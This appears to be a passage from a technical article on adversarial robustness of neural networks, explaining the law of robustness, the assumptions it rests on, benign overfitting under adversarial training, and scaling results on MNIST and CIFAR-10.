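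Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that robust classification needs a more complicated boundary between the classes. Suppose there are positive examples at (−2, 0.5) and (2, 0.5) and a negative one at (0, −0.5). The horizontal axis separates the two classes. If an attacker can shift each coordinate by up to 0.75, each example can land anywhere in a square 1.5 units wide, and the boundary must separate the positive squares from the negative one. The positive squares reach down to −0.25 and the negative square, which lies between them, reaches up to 0.25, so no straight line works. A boundary that bends upwards around the negative square does, but a model needs more parameters to represent it.

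*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) objected that Mądry and colleagues' trained networks left much of their capacity unused, and called extra capacity "a liability in terms of robustness". But capacity left unused at the end of training is weak evidence that the network never needed it. The narrow networks failed during training, and a wide network may need its spare units to avoid that failure.

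### The law of robustness

The law concerns a network's Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ between any two inputs. If a network with Lipschitz constant L gives an example a score of +1, no perturbation shorter than 1/L can make the score negative.

In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured that this slope is at least of order √(n/k) for a network with one hidden layer of k units that fits n random labels. About n/d units are enough to fit the labels, where d is the input dimension, but if the conjecture holds, fitting them with a bounded slope would take about n units, or one per example.

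One unit per example is certainly enough when the inputs have length 1 and point in nearly perpendicular directions. The network

f(x) = 10y₁ max(x₁·x − 0.9, 0) + … + 10y_n max(x_n·x − 0.9, 0)

gives each example its own unit. At x₁, the first unit contributes 10y₁ × 0.1 = y₁ and all the others contribute zero. The slope never exceeds 10 on the sphere where the inputs lie, because no input activates two units. The conjecture implies that no much smaller network could do as well.

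Bubeck and Sellke proved a general version for models with p parameters, including deep networks. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average squared error of a predictor that knows the true mean label for every input. If a model's training error is below σ² by an amount s, then with high probability, ignoring constants and logarithms,

Lipschitz constant ≥ (s/σ) × √(nd/p).

The theorem has three main assumptions:

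- The labels contain noise, so σ² is above zero. Without noise, a small smooth function might fit every label perfectly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a limited slope takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property in high dimensions, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such groups.
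- The parameters have limited size, and small changes in them cause small changes in the output.

### Why a smooth fit needs so many parameters

The proof starts with one fixed function f, chosen before anyone draws the data. Suppose its slope is at most L and the labels are +1 or −1 at random. By isoperimetry, f stays close to its average value on almost every input. That average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so to fit that label, f must differ from its average by at least 1. The chance of this on a given input is about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. With d = 784 and L = 7, it is roughly one in 9 million.

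About half of the examples carry the difficult label, so the chance that f fits the whole training set is of order exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters offers many functions to choose from, but only about e^p of them differ noticeably, ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about

exp(p − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p, which gives the law.

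### What the law implies for MNIST

For MNIST, nd is 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million. The table omits all constants and logarithms and scales the images to length 1. The last column gives 1/L, the longest perturbation that a slope of L can rule out.

| Parameters | Minimum slope L | 1/L |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 22 | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 0.15 |
| 10 million | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 47 million | 1 | 1 |

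A network with one hidden layer has about 784 weights per unit, so 47 million parameters correspond to 60,000 units, one per image. A defender who needs protection only against perturbations of length 0.1 can accept a slope of 10, which lowers the requirement to about 470,000 parameters.

The proved constants are much weaker. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves a version of the law with a main factor of 1/512. Even with the most favourable values of the other quantities and a 5% chance of failure, this version guarantees a slope above 1 on data of MNIST's size only for models with fewer than about 45 parameters. The law therefore describes how size, data and slope scale together, but it does not prove that any particular MNIST network is too small.

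Bubeck and Sellke still compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' results, in a discussion they called "highly speculative". Images of digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow, so Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which puts nd between about 1 million and 10 million. The robust networks had between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, which is closer to this range than to the roughly 10,000 that Bubeck and Sellke took from the classical rule of one parameter per equation. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion.

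The comparison mixes different quantities. Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on perturbed test images and capped how much each pixel could change, whereas the law concerns training error and straight-line distance. A match within a factor of ten is encouraging, but the effective dimension alone is uncertain by that much.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The factor d comes from isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a minimum slope of order √(n/p) for arbitrary inputs in a bounded region. For a million parameters and 60,000 images, this minimum is about 0.24, which places no real restriction on the network.

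Peter studied inputs that vary somewhat more than isoperimetry allows. The original law still holds if the model is not too large relative to the data set, but for heavily overparameterised models the guaranteed minimum slope drops to order n√d/p. The size needed for a slope of 1 then falls from 47 million parameters to about 1.7 million. Peter also constructed inputs for which extremely large models can get close to the weaker limit, so the weakening is not just an artefact of the proof.

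The law can also fail when the weights are not limited. Bubeck and Sellke built three-layer networks with enormous weights that break it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that the law holds, up to a logarithmic factor, for networks with one hidden layer that use ReLU or similar functions, however large their weights. Each ReLU unit puts a crease in the network's output, and creases in different places can't cancel one another. A limit on the overall slope therefore limits the sharpness of every crease, whatever the original weights were. Shmalo's bound depends on the number of distinct creases, so adding units that duplicate existing creases does not make a smoother fit possible.

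### Why width can still do harm

The law sets only a minimum slope, so training may produce a much steeper network. The theorem allows a model with 47 million parameters to have a slope near 1 on MNIST, but also a slope of 50. Wu, Chen and colleagues measured steeper losses around the training images in wider WideResNets, which is compatible with the law.

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) proved in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* that size is sometimes not enough for robustness. They studied models that fit their training data without adversarial training, and measured sensitivity as the slope at a new input multiplied by the input's length. In random features models with many more features than training examples (n) and input dimensions (d), sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6) for a broad class of non-linear functions. Adding features does not remove this lower bound, and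 64 times as much data doubles it. The proof requires n to grow more slowly than d^(3/2), which suggests a limit of about 22,000 examples for 784 input dimensions.

They also studied the linear model that describes a lazy network with one hidden layer. If its non-linear function is even, meaning that it gives z and −z the same output, the sensitivity is of order √(nd/p), as low as the law permits. In experiments with random features on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, the even function z² gave much lower sensitivity than the S-shaped function tanh. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

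A learner can also avoid the law by not fitting the noise. Suppose the correct labels are +1 and −1 and 10% of them are flipped at random. The mean label is then 0.8 or −0.8, and the noise level is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The law applies only to models whose squared training error is below 0.36. A small network that learns only the mean can be as smooth as the true pattern allows. Bubeck and Sellke point to early stopping as a way to do this, based partly on their interpretation of experiments by Rice and colleagues.

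A smooth fit may be undesirable when labels are false, because a steeper network could confine the error to a smaller region. If a network with slope L outputs −1 at a mislabelled positive example, its output stays negative within 1/L of that example. The error therefore covers a radius of at least 0.14 with a slope of 7, and at least 1 with a slope of 1. Whether the larger region matters depends on how many real inputs fall inside it, but the law gives no reason to expect a large network to cope better with poisoned labels.

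### Large networks that fit and still resist attack

Several theorems show that adversarial training can succeed in overparameterised models. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that, with a suitable number of training steps, the adversarial risk of a lazy two-layer network approaches the lowest risk possible for a linear model as the network's width and the amount of data grow. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) found that linear classifiers that overfit noisy labels had nearly optimal clean and robust error, provided the perturbations were moderate.

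Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, questioned whether that second result involves overfitting, because its proof does not show that the robust training error is small. They supplied the missing proof for networks with one hidden layer. Wang and Arora had also worked on the 2021 poisoning experiments in which very wide networks did worse.

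The data form two clusters, centred at μ and −μ, and a small constant share of the labels are false. The attacker can move each input by a distance of up to α, which must not exceed ‖μ‖, half the distance between the centres. Adversarial training drives the robust training loss to almost zero, even on the false labels. Clean test error still stays close to the noise rate, and so does robust test error if α is small enough. The width can grow exponentially with the number of examples, far beyond the limits in the 2021 theorems, but the starting weights must shrink as the network widens.

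Like the earlier theorems on benign overfitting under flipped labels, this theorem applies only when the data have far more input dimensions than examples. If the unspecified constant is set to 1 and the chance of failure to 5%, 1,000 examples require about 10 million dimensions. Wang, Zhang and Arora suggest medical scans and DNA sequences as data of this type.

The perturbation radius matters even more in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*. Under small perturbations, the simplified transformer learns which image patches to attend to, much as in ordinary training. Under moderate perturbations, its attention barely changes and it behaves like a linear model. If q is the radius divided by the strength of the true signal, the limit on robust error is the limit on clean error raised to the power (1 − q)². For example, when q = 0.5, a clean limit of 0.03% gives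 a robust limit of about 13%. The theorem does not cover perturbations larger than the signal.

Shi and colleagues asked how large a network must be for a robust fit to exist, leaving aside whether training would find it. Earlier work had shown that the required size can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even when the classes are well separated. Shi and colleagues proved that slightly more parameters than examples are enough if the target function is smooth, the data are of high quality and the classes are at least twice the attack radius apart. CIFAR-10 easily meets the last condition, since training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some colour value and twice the usual attack radius is about 0.06.

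This need not conflict with the law of robustness. With p = n, the law permits a slope of √d, or 28 for MNIST, which protects against perturbations of up to about 0.036. In principle, then, a small network can be enough when the perturbation radius is small.

All these results depend on adversarial training or on a carefully constructed network. A model that fits noisy data through ordinary training can have low clean error but poor robustness. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) shows this for linear regression and lazy networks.

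### What scaling buys in practice

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of size over a much wider range. They adversarially trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from generators of varying quality. The networks saw almost every image only once. For each generator, the loss approximately followed Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for language models, A/N^α + B/D^β + E, with D now the number of images. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and it falls as the images become more realistic.

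As with language models, the best use of extra computation was to increase network size and training data at about the same rate. The previous record network had 267 million parameters and classified 70.69% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack. With the same computation, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%. With more computation, a 94-layer network trained on 500 million samples set a record at the time of 73.71% under AutoAttack and classified 93.68% of clean images correctly.

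Like the formulas for language models, this scaling law can't show that larger networks do worse. It also uses only parameter counts, so it doesn't separate the effects of depth and width, even though the set includes networks that differ only in width: two with 28 layers, at 6 million and 53 million parameters, and three with 82 layers. The comparison between networks of 79 million and 267 million parameters is more useful to someone choosing a network, and there the smaller one did better because it had more data.

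These results also suggest that the law of robustness did not limit the networks. For 100 million CIFAR-10 images, nd is about 300 billion, almost 1,000 times the number of parameters in the largest network in the fits. More data improved robustness, probably because a network that sees each image once has little opportunity to fit the noise in that image. If the networks had needed to fit every image smoothly, more data would have made the task harder.

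Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much anyone scaled up this method. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the record network. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 perturbed images that the record network had misclassified, and their answers imply an average human accuracy of about 90% on the full test set. Using these answers and GPT-4's, they judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.
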